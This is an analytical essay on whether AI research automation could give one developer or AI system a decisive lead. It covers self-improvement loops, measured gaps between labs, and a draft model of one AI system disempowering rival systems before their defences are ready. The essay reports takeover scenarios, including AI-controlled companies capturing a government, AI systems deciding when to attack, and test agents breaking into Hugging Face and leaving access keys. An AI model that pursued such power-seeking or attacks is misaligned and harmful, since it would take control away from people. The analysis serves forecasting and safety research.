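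These numbers measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But a July note from METR (2026) suggests several reasons why research might not have sped up nearly as much. AI may write longer code than people would for the same purpose, much of the code may be for minor jobs nobody would have bothered with before, and researchers may be producing some of it because they enjoy it.

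The system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that Anthropic staff estimated the model made them about four times as productive. It also puts the overall speed-up of research and development well below twofold. Both could be true, because progress also depends on compute, which doesn't increase when researchers work faster. Estimates differ on how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. METR's note gives a guess of about 3.5 times and suggests this could happen within a year or so. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5 times, and infers a figure of about 8 from the views of forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40 times.

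These guesses imply very different views about compute. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to labour productivity raised to some power. If doubling the pace takes a 3.5-fold gain in productivity, the exponent is about 0.55; if it takes a 40-fold gain, the exponent is about 0.19. A fourfold gain in productivity would then slightly more than double the pace of progress in the first case, but raise it by only 30 per cent in the second.

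Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the whole loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index, and the number of points that better software adds. If the returns are 1 and the software quantity is 6.5, as they estimate, the product exceeds 1 only if each point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if research effort rose fourfold over that range, which they consider very likely to be an overestimate, each point added only about 9 per cent. They conclude that the feedback loops are not currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops appear to be strengthening.

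The 9 per cent is an average over a period that began with AI of doubtful use to engineers and ended with it writing most of their code. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. But if the true gain in research effort was well short of twofold, as Anthropic's system card suggests, the loop is much weaker than the average implies. In a note from METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

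Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more confident that a runaway is not close. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' formula gives the same range if AI has multiplied total research effort by about 1.3 to 1.6, rather than by 4. Naam also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that progress requires exponentially more money and compute, and that AI progress overall shows no sign of accelerating.

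METR has since published evidence against the last of these points. In passages that Noahpinion quotes, METR says that progress accelerated in late 2025, that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that AI accounts for a majority of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. This evidence comes from Anthropic's private data and internal capability index, so outsiders cannot check it. The 80 per cent figure also does not measure the size of the acceleration. If progress were 1.5 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.4 of the extra 0.5. That would be important for forecasting, but it would turn a four-month lead into only a somewhat larger advantage, far below the ratios near the end of an accelerating curve.

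Chan and colleagues accept that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. The evidence so far suggests that AI has begun to speed up AI research, by less than a factor of two at the one company with detailed figures, and that the loop probably does not yet sustain itself. Since the loop seems to be getting stronger with each generation of models, this evidence is much more informative about 2026 than about 2028.

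A rival might also learn of an acceleration too late to respond. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, and they publish almost nothing about how much compute they use to run AI systems that do research, which is one of the figures needed to calculate how strong the self-improvement loop is. *When AI Builds AI* reports on an expert workshop that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. It describes automated AI research as a potential source of major strategic surprise, although the participants disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were.

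### Faster research and power over others

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve AI much more at some things than others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful elsewhere in the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. AI systems learn fastest where they can quickly check whether an attempt has worked, as in programming and mathematics, so they could become extraordinary at AI research but remain mediocre at running a factory or negotiating with a government. For this reason, Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every domain.

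Such a spurt might also end quickly. If training a model takes two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, then making that step free only halves the total cost. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Superiority in one decisive field may be enough for dominance, and in hacking a program can quickly check whether an attempt has succeeded. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace. They also point out that the defenders' software might improve just as fast as the attackers', which would make faster progress in hacking alone less dangerous if the defenders had similar AI systems and used them.

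All these estimates are based on how AI is built now, so they would be a poor guide if the method suddenly changed. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that researchers have yet to discover a fairly simple core of intelligence, and cites the human brain as proof that it exists. Whoever found it could build a far more powerful AI that needed much less compute, causing a sharp takeoff in one place before the world had prepared for it. Such a discovery could put a project far ahead without a long period of accelerating growth, and a shortage of chips would matter much less. The brain does show that learning can be far more efficient than in today's AI systems, but it gives much less reason to expect that one project would find the method all at once and keep it to itself.

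## How large the leader's advantage is and how fast rivals catch up

One project might gain a decisive lead even if progress stays gradual. Kokotajlo tried to show how in a 2019 post, starting from Paul Christiano's view that the transition to advanced AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. That view is usually used to support the opposite conclusion.

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a pilot fighting planes 30 years older than his own could keep shooting them down until he ran out of ammunition. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of winning a war against the entire world of 1910.

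If technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress takes between 3.6 months and 3 years, so a lead of that length might be enough to take over the world. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project or system would be in that position, even in a slow takeoff.

The historical comparison overstates the leader's advantage. Germany's tanks and aircraft needed more fuel, steel and spare parts than the world of 1910 could have supplied. A great power also starts with a large share of the world's people and factories, which an AI company does not have.

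Kokotajlo also explained how a project could stay ahead without inventing more than all its rivals combined. He assumed that each project can use all the public ideas but only its own secret ones. If a field has 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 50 secret ideas, and each of 20 rivals has 20, then the leader works with 1,050 ideas and each rival with 1,020, even though the rivals have up to 400 secret ideas between them.

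He expected the leader to keep these secrets long enough because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not speed up 10 to 100 times. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The leader also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, since rich backers had already funded companies such as DeepMind through years of losses.

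### The mistake about time

Kokotajlo later found a flaw in this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

A leader can get further ahead in ideas while its lead in time shrinks. Suppose a follower discovers 10 ideas a year and the leader has 30 more than it does. The leader is then three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. Even if the leader doubles its stock of secret ideas to 60 in the meantime, its lead still falls from three years to about seven months.

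Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens to the projects if both keep all their discoveries secret, as assumed in the earlier example of a follower that repeats the leader's progress after four months. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the follower can use those ideas too, as if a wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance between the cars then grows only slightly, and the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind.

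One reader asked whether the power to take over the world depends on the lead in ideas, in which case the shrinking lead in time would not matter. Kokotajlo thought this might be a better way to build the model, but it doesn't make his argument work. If a 30-year lead was decisive at the old pace, the leader in the example above needs to be 300 ideas ahead, which is a three-year lead at the new pace. A leader with 60 secret ideas has a fifth of what it needs, whether the lead is measured in ideas or in years. As Kokotajlo puts it, keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

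He still thought a decisive lead was possible, and that a company doing 30 per cent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain one. He also thought such a lead was probably still more likely than in the past, because spying might not speed up as much as research, but he was unsure whether this would outweigh the effect he had missed.

Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that uses AI to take over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it. Usually, he imagined that the company's own AI systems had already taken control of the company. For such a company, being ahead of other AI developers would matter less than being better at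 politics than the officials and voters it had to influence.

### How rivals catch up

With Kokotajlo's correction, the result depends on how much of the leader's progress stays private. Rivals can get a project's knowledge in several ways, and each gives them something different.

Rivals can catch up by using published methods. Situational Awareness, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, cites Yi-34B, a Chinese model that used essentially the same design as Meta's openly released Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. A successful product can help rivals even if its makers publish nothing, because it shows them what is worth attempting. Google seemed far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but Aschenbrenner judged that it was competing seriously a year and a half later.

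A rival can also copy a released model's behaviour by asking it a great many questions and training its own model on the answers. This gives the rival some of the leader's results without revealing how the leader got them. It does not work on a model the leader keeps to itself.

Employees who change jobs take with them practical knowledge that may never appear in a paper, such as which approaches failed. But people don't change jobs faster when AI improves faster. If software doubles in quality every month, an engineer who spends six months between jobs brings knowledge that is six doublings out of date.

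Trade lets others benefit from a discovery without learning the secret behind it, since a company can sell a program's answers and keep the program. But trade also brings people into contact with the technology, some of whom will copy it. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks a single AI company can guard its secrets better than a whole economy could.

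A rival that steals the leader's technology can gain all of it at once. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their most important algorithms. It could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. If a thief copies the leader's model every six months, takes a month to put each copy to use and makes no progress of its own, it is always between one and seven months behind. If AI doubles in quality every six months, the leader's model is never much more than twice as good as the thief's. If AI doubles in quality every month, the leader's model is between 2 and 128 times as good.

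A rival that steals a model capable of AI research can use it to keep advancing between thefts. With about as many chips as the leader, the rival could start its own intelligence explosion about a month behind, and Aschenbrenner warns that it might even overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions.

### What keeps a leader ahead

Chips are harder to copy than software. If two projects have the same model because it was stolen, but one has ten times as many chips, that project can run ten times as many automated researchers. Aschenbrenner expected America's better algorithms to become as valuable as a training cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he thought China might match America's chips and build more power stations. China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He estimated that Nvidia's chips gave only two to three times as much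 performance per dollar as China's best equivalents.

Kokotajlo notes that the leading project also attracts staff and investors more easily, collects more data as more people use its product, and may lobby for regulations that hinder competitors. However, a leader that sells nothing to protect its secrets may lose the revenue that pays for chips. The faster the economy grows, the more this costs the leader, because competitors that sell their technology can reinvest the profits at a higher rate.

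A company can partly avoid this dilemma by selling access to an older model and keeping its best one for its own research. The benefit today is probably modest. If a private model made a company's research 20 per cent faster than its rivals', a year's work would add about two and a half months to its lead, and a single theft could undo that gain.

### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

Some effects extend a leader's advantage and others erode it, and a mathematical model can help show which are stronger. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies. It defines a "decisive economic advantage" as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower cannot restore the balance within any relevant period. Having this advantage does not imply that the leader could win a war or would want to.

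The model tracks the gaps between the leader and the follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, which produces experience that improves the AI and makes the economy rich enough to afford more hardware. These effects tend to widen the gaps, while the spread of knowledge and the follower's own investment tend to narrow them.

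In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Once the initial head start is over, the model reduces to two equations, which are easier to read with slightly different symbols from Sytsma's:

dx/dt = b₁z − c₁x

dz/dt = b₂x − c₂z

Here *x* is the gap in quality and *z* is the gap in use. Both are logarithms, so zero means equality. The numbers *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the rates at which each gap would close on its own, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ measure how strongly each gap widens the other. If both *c*s are positive, the gaps close when *c*₁ × *c*₂ is greater than *b*₁ × *b*₂ and grow when it is smaller. For instance, if both *c*s are 0.2 a year, the gaps eventually shrink by about 10 per cent a year when both *b*s are 0.1, and eventually grow by about 10 per cent a year when both are 0.3. In an intelligence explosion, *c*₁ is negative, so a gap in quality widens itself.

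Under this condition, a lead of any size will disappear if the forces that close it are stronger than those that widen it, and will grow if they are weaker. Its initial size affects only how long this takes.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, choosing most of the parameters at random from wide ranges and giving the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. The leader's and follower's economies converged in about 21 per cent of runs. In about 51 per cent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, and in the rest the gap grew more slowly. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent. The share that converged stayed at about a fifth.

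These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values chosen for the model's inputs. Sytsma let the quality gap's effect on itself vary evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so in about 62 per cent of runs the gap widened itself from the start. Those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs produced one, and in 80 of those the leader got there by reinvesting its extra income in hardware. The maximum of 0.50 rests on rough assumptions, including that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain from automated AI research. A smaller maximum would have produced fewer extreme results.

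Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. The stronger of his two strategies restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its learning from use. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 per cent of the cases with one. Responding earlier generally helped more than responding more forcefully. It is unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would impose such restrictions, especially if it depended on the leader's products.

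The forces that close a gap are also proportional to its size in the equations. Sytsma notes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, gaps that now grow without limit would instead settle at a very large size. The model leaves out alliances and assumes that AI does what its owners want. The hundredfold gap also took about ten years on average to develop, even in the runs with an intelligence explosion, so Sytsma's results are more relevant to economic rivalry than to a machine that might take control within months.

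### How far apart developers are now

The best public measurements of the gaps come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. On its Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. This table gives the highest-scoring model listed for each of nine developers by mid-June 2026.

| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
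| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | 148.6–158.0 |
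| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | 146.2–155.3 |

GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

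That figure is for individual models, and companies can stay ahead for longer. In Epoch's table, OpenAI had the highest-scoring model from December 2025 to June 2026, with three changes in which of its models was on top.

Some changes of leader are also too small to mean much. Epoch's table puts GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, while a listing that ProPakistani reported put GPT-5.5 Pro one point behind. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in one edition of Epoch's data and slightly behind it in a later one. If small revisions can reverse the order, the number of lead changes partly reflects noise. But noise is unlikely to hide a leader that is far ahead of everyone else on these tests.

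The lag between countries is longer. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed American ones by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. The 2026 scores are consistent with this. Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, about six months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4.

Open-weight models are those anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in Epoch's previous estimate from October 2025. The average gap was 8 points, which is about a 3.4-fold difference in software efficiency on the rough conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use.

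The lag may be longer than four months. Edwards and Emberson compare the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In Epoch's table, no open-weight model scored above GPT-5's 150 until April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release. The error ranges are about ten points wide, so the estimate depends heavily on how close a model's score must be to count as having caught up.

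### How these measurements can mislead

Epoch can test only the models it has access to, so the public gap between two companies is accurate only if both hold their models back for the same length of time. If the leader waits six months and its rival waits one, the real lead is five months longer than it appears. A company that wanted to hide an intelligence explosion would have a strong reason to wait.

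Even after a model is released, outsiders may be unable to use all of its abilities. The developer might, for example, let only a small group of approved testers use its full hacking abilities. Two companies whose models score equally on a general index might therefore offer the public very different abilities, and a rival cannot imitate answers that the public version does not give. Such limits make it harder for attackers to obtain a dangerous ability, but they also mean that fewer parties have it, and the developer is one of them.

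A general index may also miss the abilities that matter most. A company could score average on a broad set of tests and still be well ahead in hacking or automating AI research. And a developer can train a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally good at unfamiliar work, so a follower can appear closer to the leader than it is.

A lag of the same number of months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the highest score in Epoch's table rose by about 11 points, or 1.3 a month. At that rate, a four-month lag equals about 5 points. If progress became four times as fast, the same lag would be about 21 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. But if most new ideas were still public, the lag would shrink, for the reason that Kokotajlo had overlooked. We cannot tell from today's data whether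 it would, because the data come from a period when companies could still imitate one another's released models and people still did much of the research.

### How large a lead each position needs

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He concludes that a lead of one to three years would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons, and that a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

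If military technology advanced ten times faster than usual, a lead worth 20 to 30 years of normal progress would take two to three years to build up. The measured gaps are shorter, with a maximum of 14 months between American and Chinese models. A seven-week lead would be worth 20 to 30 years only if progress were about 150 to 220 times faster than usual, and a seven-month lead only if it were roughly 35 to 50 times faster. The leader would also need time to manufacture its new weapons. Hacking requires much less manufacturing, so it is the most likely way for a short lead to become decisive.

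The view that a superintelligence would be one power among many depends on the leader staying weaker than the combined rivals who might unite against it. Suppose each of five rivals has as many chips as the leader, and their capabilities simply add up. The leader outmatches all five together once its software is more than five times as good as theirs, which takes about 2.3 doublings. To open that gap, software would have to double every three weeks if the rivals are seven weeks behind, or every three months if they are seven months behind. The estimates in the previous section suggest that software now doubles every four to eight months, so the balance looks fairly secure for now if the rivals are seven weeks behind, but much less secure if they are seven months behind.

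A lead can also give the leader time to be careful. Aschenbrenner suggests that a leader might need to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe, and that a two-month lead would be too short for this. On Epoch's average, the United States as a whole could just barely delay that long without falling behind China, but a single American company with a seven-week lead would fall behind its domestic rivals unless they stopped too.

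Many AI systems could harm people together, or one could give a small group the means to cause a catastrophe, without any system being ahead of the others. A short lag makes these dangers worse in one respect. When a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, its developer can monitor users and refuse their requests. If open-weight models acquire the same ability four months later, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy that nobody monitors and that the open model's developer cannot withdraw.

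## Whether a defence could be ready before an attack

A follower seven weeks behind the leader is fairly safe if a decisive attack takes a year to prepare, but in great danger if it takes a weekend. The length of a lead therefore matters only relative to how long the leader needs to attack and how long the follower needs to protect itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the philosophers who argued that many superintelligences would probably be safer for people than one, modelled this comparison in "The Polarity Problem". The paper seems to have remained a draft, since the Center for AI Safety's *Simon Goldstein* page lists it without a journal but marks another of the pair's papers as published.

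### The race between the first system and the second

The model has two AI systems, and each could pursue its goals more freely if the other were out of the way. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence. The first system prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. Four durations describe the race:

- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment a system exists until it is acting on its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. This is a narrower meaning of "takeoff" than usual, since the system need not be superintelligent by the end.
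- Lag time (LT) is the interval between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long a system then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs to plan and carry out a defence.

Start a clock when the first system's takeoff begins. That system can attack at time TT + AT. The second system begins its takeoff LT later, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The first system wins if

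TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

and subtracting TT from both sides leaves

AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time doesn't affect whether the defence is ready first, because in the model both systems have the same takeoff time, so a longer takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, then with a takeoff of 10 days the defence is ready on day 28, 12 days before the attack on day 40. With a takeoff of 1,000 days, the defence is ready on day 1,018, still 12 days before the attack on day 1,030.

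The second system can defend itself in time only if its lag plus the time its defence takes is less than the time the attack takes. This condition favours the attacker. If attacks and defences take equally long, the second system always loses, because it starts later. It also loses whenever the lag alone is longer than the attack. It can lose even when the lag and the defence are each shorter than the attack. For example, if the attack takes 10 days, the lag is 6 days and the defence takes 5, the defence is ready one day too late.

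Nobody knows these durations, but the simplest way to turn guesses about them into probabilities is to rank the durations by length. Someone who expects a lag of months, an attack of days and a defence that takes half as long as the attack might be 92 per cent confident that the attack will be shorter than the lag, the defence or both. That person should then give the first system at least a 92 per cent chance of winning. In the remaining 8 per cent of cases, the attack takes longest, and the result depends on the exact lengths.

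Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give two examples in which each duration follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance that the first system wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | nearly 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.003 |

With a lag of 60, the lag and defence together exceed the attack by 57 on average. If the three durations are independent, the standard deviation of this margin is the square root of 9 + 1 + 1, or about 3.3. The average margin is therefore 17 standard deviations above zero, so the first system is practically certain to win. With a lag of 15, the margin averages −12, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The first system then wins only if the margin is at least 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which has a probability of about 0.003.

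The second result depends heavily on the narrow ranges. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack were 10 and 15 instead of 3, with the same averages, the first system would win about a quarter of the time. Nobody can predict to within a few days how long an AI system would need to disable a rival, so the 0.003 figure illustrates the method and shouldn't reassure anyone.

### What happens when both sides speed up

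If the two takeoffs differ in length, the difference must be added back into the inequality. Suppose the developers of the second system add safety measures that lengthen its takeoff by 20 days. In the example with a 15-day lag, the attack is ready after 30 days and the defence after 38, so the first system wins. A follower that copies the leader's methods might have a shorter takeoff, which would help the defence.

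Acceleration matters even if the takeoffs are equal. Bostrom thought a six-month lead could become decisive because growth is fastest near the end of a takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein disagree, and conclude that the shape of the takeoff makes no difference. They reach this conclusion because they treat the time needed to prepare an attack as fixed, but a system that becomes more capable while it prepares will finish sooner.

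In the same example, suppose each system's working speed doubles every 10 days once its own takeoff is over. The leader then finishes 30 days' worth of preparation by about day 16, counting from the end of its takeoff. The follower's defence is not ready until almost day 18, so the attack now comes first. If speed doubled only every four months, the attack would still take about 28 days, and the defence would be ready well before then. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to a gradual takeoff but a poor one to an intelligence explosion, the case that worries Bostrom most.

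Slowing everyone down can instead help the defence. In another of the draft's examples, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the lag is 51 days, so the attack is ready one day before the defence. If both systems have fewer resources and take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defence 75. With the same lag, the defence is ready 24 days before the attack.

This works only if attacks take longer than defences and the lag stays the same. A shortage of chips might slow the follower's research as well. If the lag also grew by half, to 76.5 days, the attack would again be ready first, by a day and a half.

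### More rivals, and the decision to attack

To end up alone, a leader with several rivals has to attack each one before its defence is ready. If every rival needs the same time to prepare a defence, and the leader can attack each of them equally quickly, only the closest rival matters. It has the shortest lag, so its defence will be ready first, and an attack that comes before then can come before the others' defences too. Under these conditions, adding rivals that are further behind doesn't make it harder for the leader to end up alone.

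Extra rivals help if they narrow the capability gap behind the leader, force it to divide its resources among many targets, or differ so much in design that it needs a new attack for each. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention all of these effects but warn that a greater variety of systems would be harder to align by any one method. More projects would also make it harder for people to detect and disable a dangerous system, or to agree not to build one.

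In later versions of the model, the systems choose whether to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 40. It should attack if its chance of success is above one in six. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, because others would retaliate or refuse to trade with it, it should attack only if its chance is above one in two. Making failure worse for the leader could therefore protect a follower that has no complete defence, unless the leader is nearly certain to win.

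The draft also recommends keeping AI systems uncertain about one another's abilities. A system that does not know whether it is ahead has to worry about being attacked while it is preparing its own attack and has no defence. But Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that the difficulty of measuring what AI systems can do makes conflict between them and people more likely, because the two sides may fail to agree on a peaceful settlement. The draft reaches a different conclusion because it assumes that AI systems will not bargain with each other. If they can bargain, hiding their strength may prevent the deals that would keep the peace.

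### Defences that partly work

A defence in the model is either complete, in which case it stops every attack from then on, or useless. Real defences usually reduce the chance of a successful attack or limit the damage. The draft does not model these, but a note suggests two formulas for the leader's chance of victory:

C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)  or  1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are the amounts of computing power that the leader and the follower use in the conflict, and *m* and *k* are constants that set how much an advantage raises the chance of winning. The first formula depends on the ratio between the two amounts. If *m* is 1, a leader that uses twice as much as the follower wins two-thirds of the time, whether the amounts are 20 and 10 or 200 and 100. The second formula depends on the difference, so if *k* is 0.1, the leader's chance is 73 per cent with 20 against 10 and more than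 99.99 per cent with 200 against 100. If both sides are growing quickly, the choice of formula could matter more than the size of the lead, and there are no past wars between AI systems on which to base that choice.

The model does not include people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think other theories of conflict would suit humans better, because humans have no takeoff and no lag, and disempowering them would probably look more like a conventional war. An AI system could therefore win the race in the model by disabling the only other system like it, and still face every army in the world. The model also omits human defenders, who could start work long before either system exists.

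### Starting before the first system exists

The draft recommends a "defence head start", in which engineers would find and repair weaknesses in their own AI system in advance so that it would need less time to defend itself. This would not be enough in the example with a lag of 60 days and an attack of 6 days. Even if the second system could defend itself instantly, the attack would come 54 days before that system finished its takeoff.

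Drexler's proposal, in which governments use specialised AI services to design and build defences in advance, changes the race itself. Let *D* be the time the world needs to build a defence without help from either system, and *H* the time by which this work starts before the first takeoff. The defence is ready at *D* − *H*, so the first system now wins only if

TT + AT < D − H

The lag no longer matters because the follower doesn't have to build its own defence. Takeoff time matters again because a longer takeoff now delays only the attack. If the defence takes two years to build, the takeoff lasts 100 days and the attack takes 6, work on the defence must start at least 624 days before the takeoff begins. If the takeoff lasts only 10 days, work must start at least 714 days before. A faster takeoff leaves the defenders less time, but if they start early enough, the defence can be ready before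 the attack however fast the takeoff is and however long the lag.

Defenders have to guess what an attacker cleverer than they are would try, and the attacker can study their defences before it acts. Defences also go out of date. A team that fixed every flaw in a power grid's software last year may not have fixed those introduced by this year's update. A defence therefore stays ready only if somebody maintains it, possibly for many years without an attack to justify the cost.

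### Whether more effort helps the defender

A long head start helps most if additional effort favours the defence. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe use simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws to study how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In both cases, rising investment favours attackers when it is low and defenders once it is high enough.

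When an attacker and a defender both get better at finding flaws, the attacker can gain at first and then lose that advantage. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently has the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. The attacker can use a flaw that it has found and the defender has missed, so it has 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) usable flaws on average. If each side finds 1 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has about one to use. If each finds half, it has 25. If each finds 99 per cent, it has about one again, and at 99.9 per cent it usually has none. Similarly, a raiding party can walk through the gaps between a few border guards, but not once there are enough guards to close them.

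Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that this pattern may help explain the effects of AI that scales up what attackers and defenders already do. If so, the same AI tools could make a neglected program more dangerous and a well-maintained one safer. Defenders also have to adopt the tools about as quickly as attackers do. If an attacker finds 99 of the 100 flaws and the defender finds only one, the attacker will have about 98 left to use.

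The draft reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from this research. It argues that attackers usually have the advantage in cybersecurity when investment is low, so defences will probably take longer to prepare than attacks. The first system would then win whatever the lag. However, a flaw lets an attacker into one program, whereas an attack in the model has to permanently disempower a rival that might have copies of itself in many places. Two superintelligences that could each inspect all of their own software might also be near the high-investment end of the curve, where defenders do better.

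### AI and hacking in 2025 and 2026

Hacking used to require scarce human skill, which limited the number of attacks. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in technology, replacing human labour with AI could remove that limit and lead to far more attacks.

Defenders can offset a large increase in attacks by adding layers of protection. If a system has three layers and each independently stops 90 per cent of attacks, one attack in 1,000 gets through. With six layers, one in a million does, so the three extra layers would cancel out a thousandfold increase in attacks. The calculation fails if the layers share a weakness, such as an administrator's password that opens all of them, or if attackers learn from each failure.

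*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine asymmetries that favour defenders and nine that favour attackers. One advantage for defenders is that attackers must penetrate all the defences, and one for attackers is that they need only one success. Both can be true because each attack must pass every layer on its path, but attackers can try many paths and victims. The paper also lists defenders' greater bureaucracy and need for reliability, and AI may do little about either. If AI helps attackers exploit a new flaw within a day, but a hospital needs 30 days to test and install the repair, the hospital is exposed for 29 days even if AI wrote the repair in a minute.

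In OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026, models solved 78 per cent of the tasks at least once. The agents broke into Hugging Face within about five days of the first request for help. Six days later, keys they left behind still gave access to one of OpenAI's services.

Five days is close to the attack time of 6 in the draft's first example, if its units are days, but the agents did not disempower anyone. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* distinguishes tactics, which move at the speed of the network, from strategy, which moves more slowly. A quick break-in is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to permanently disable a rival.

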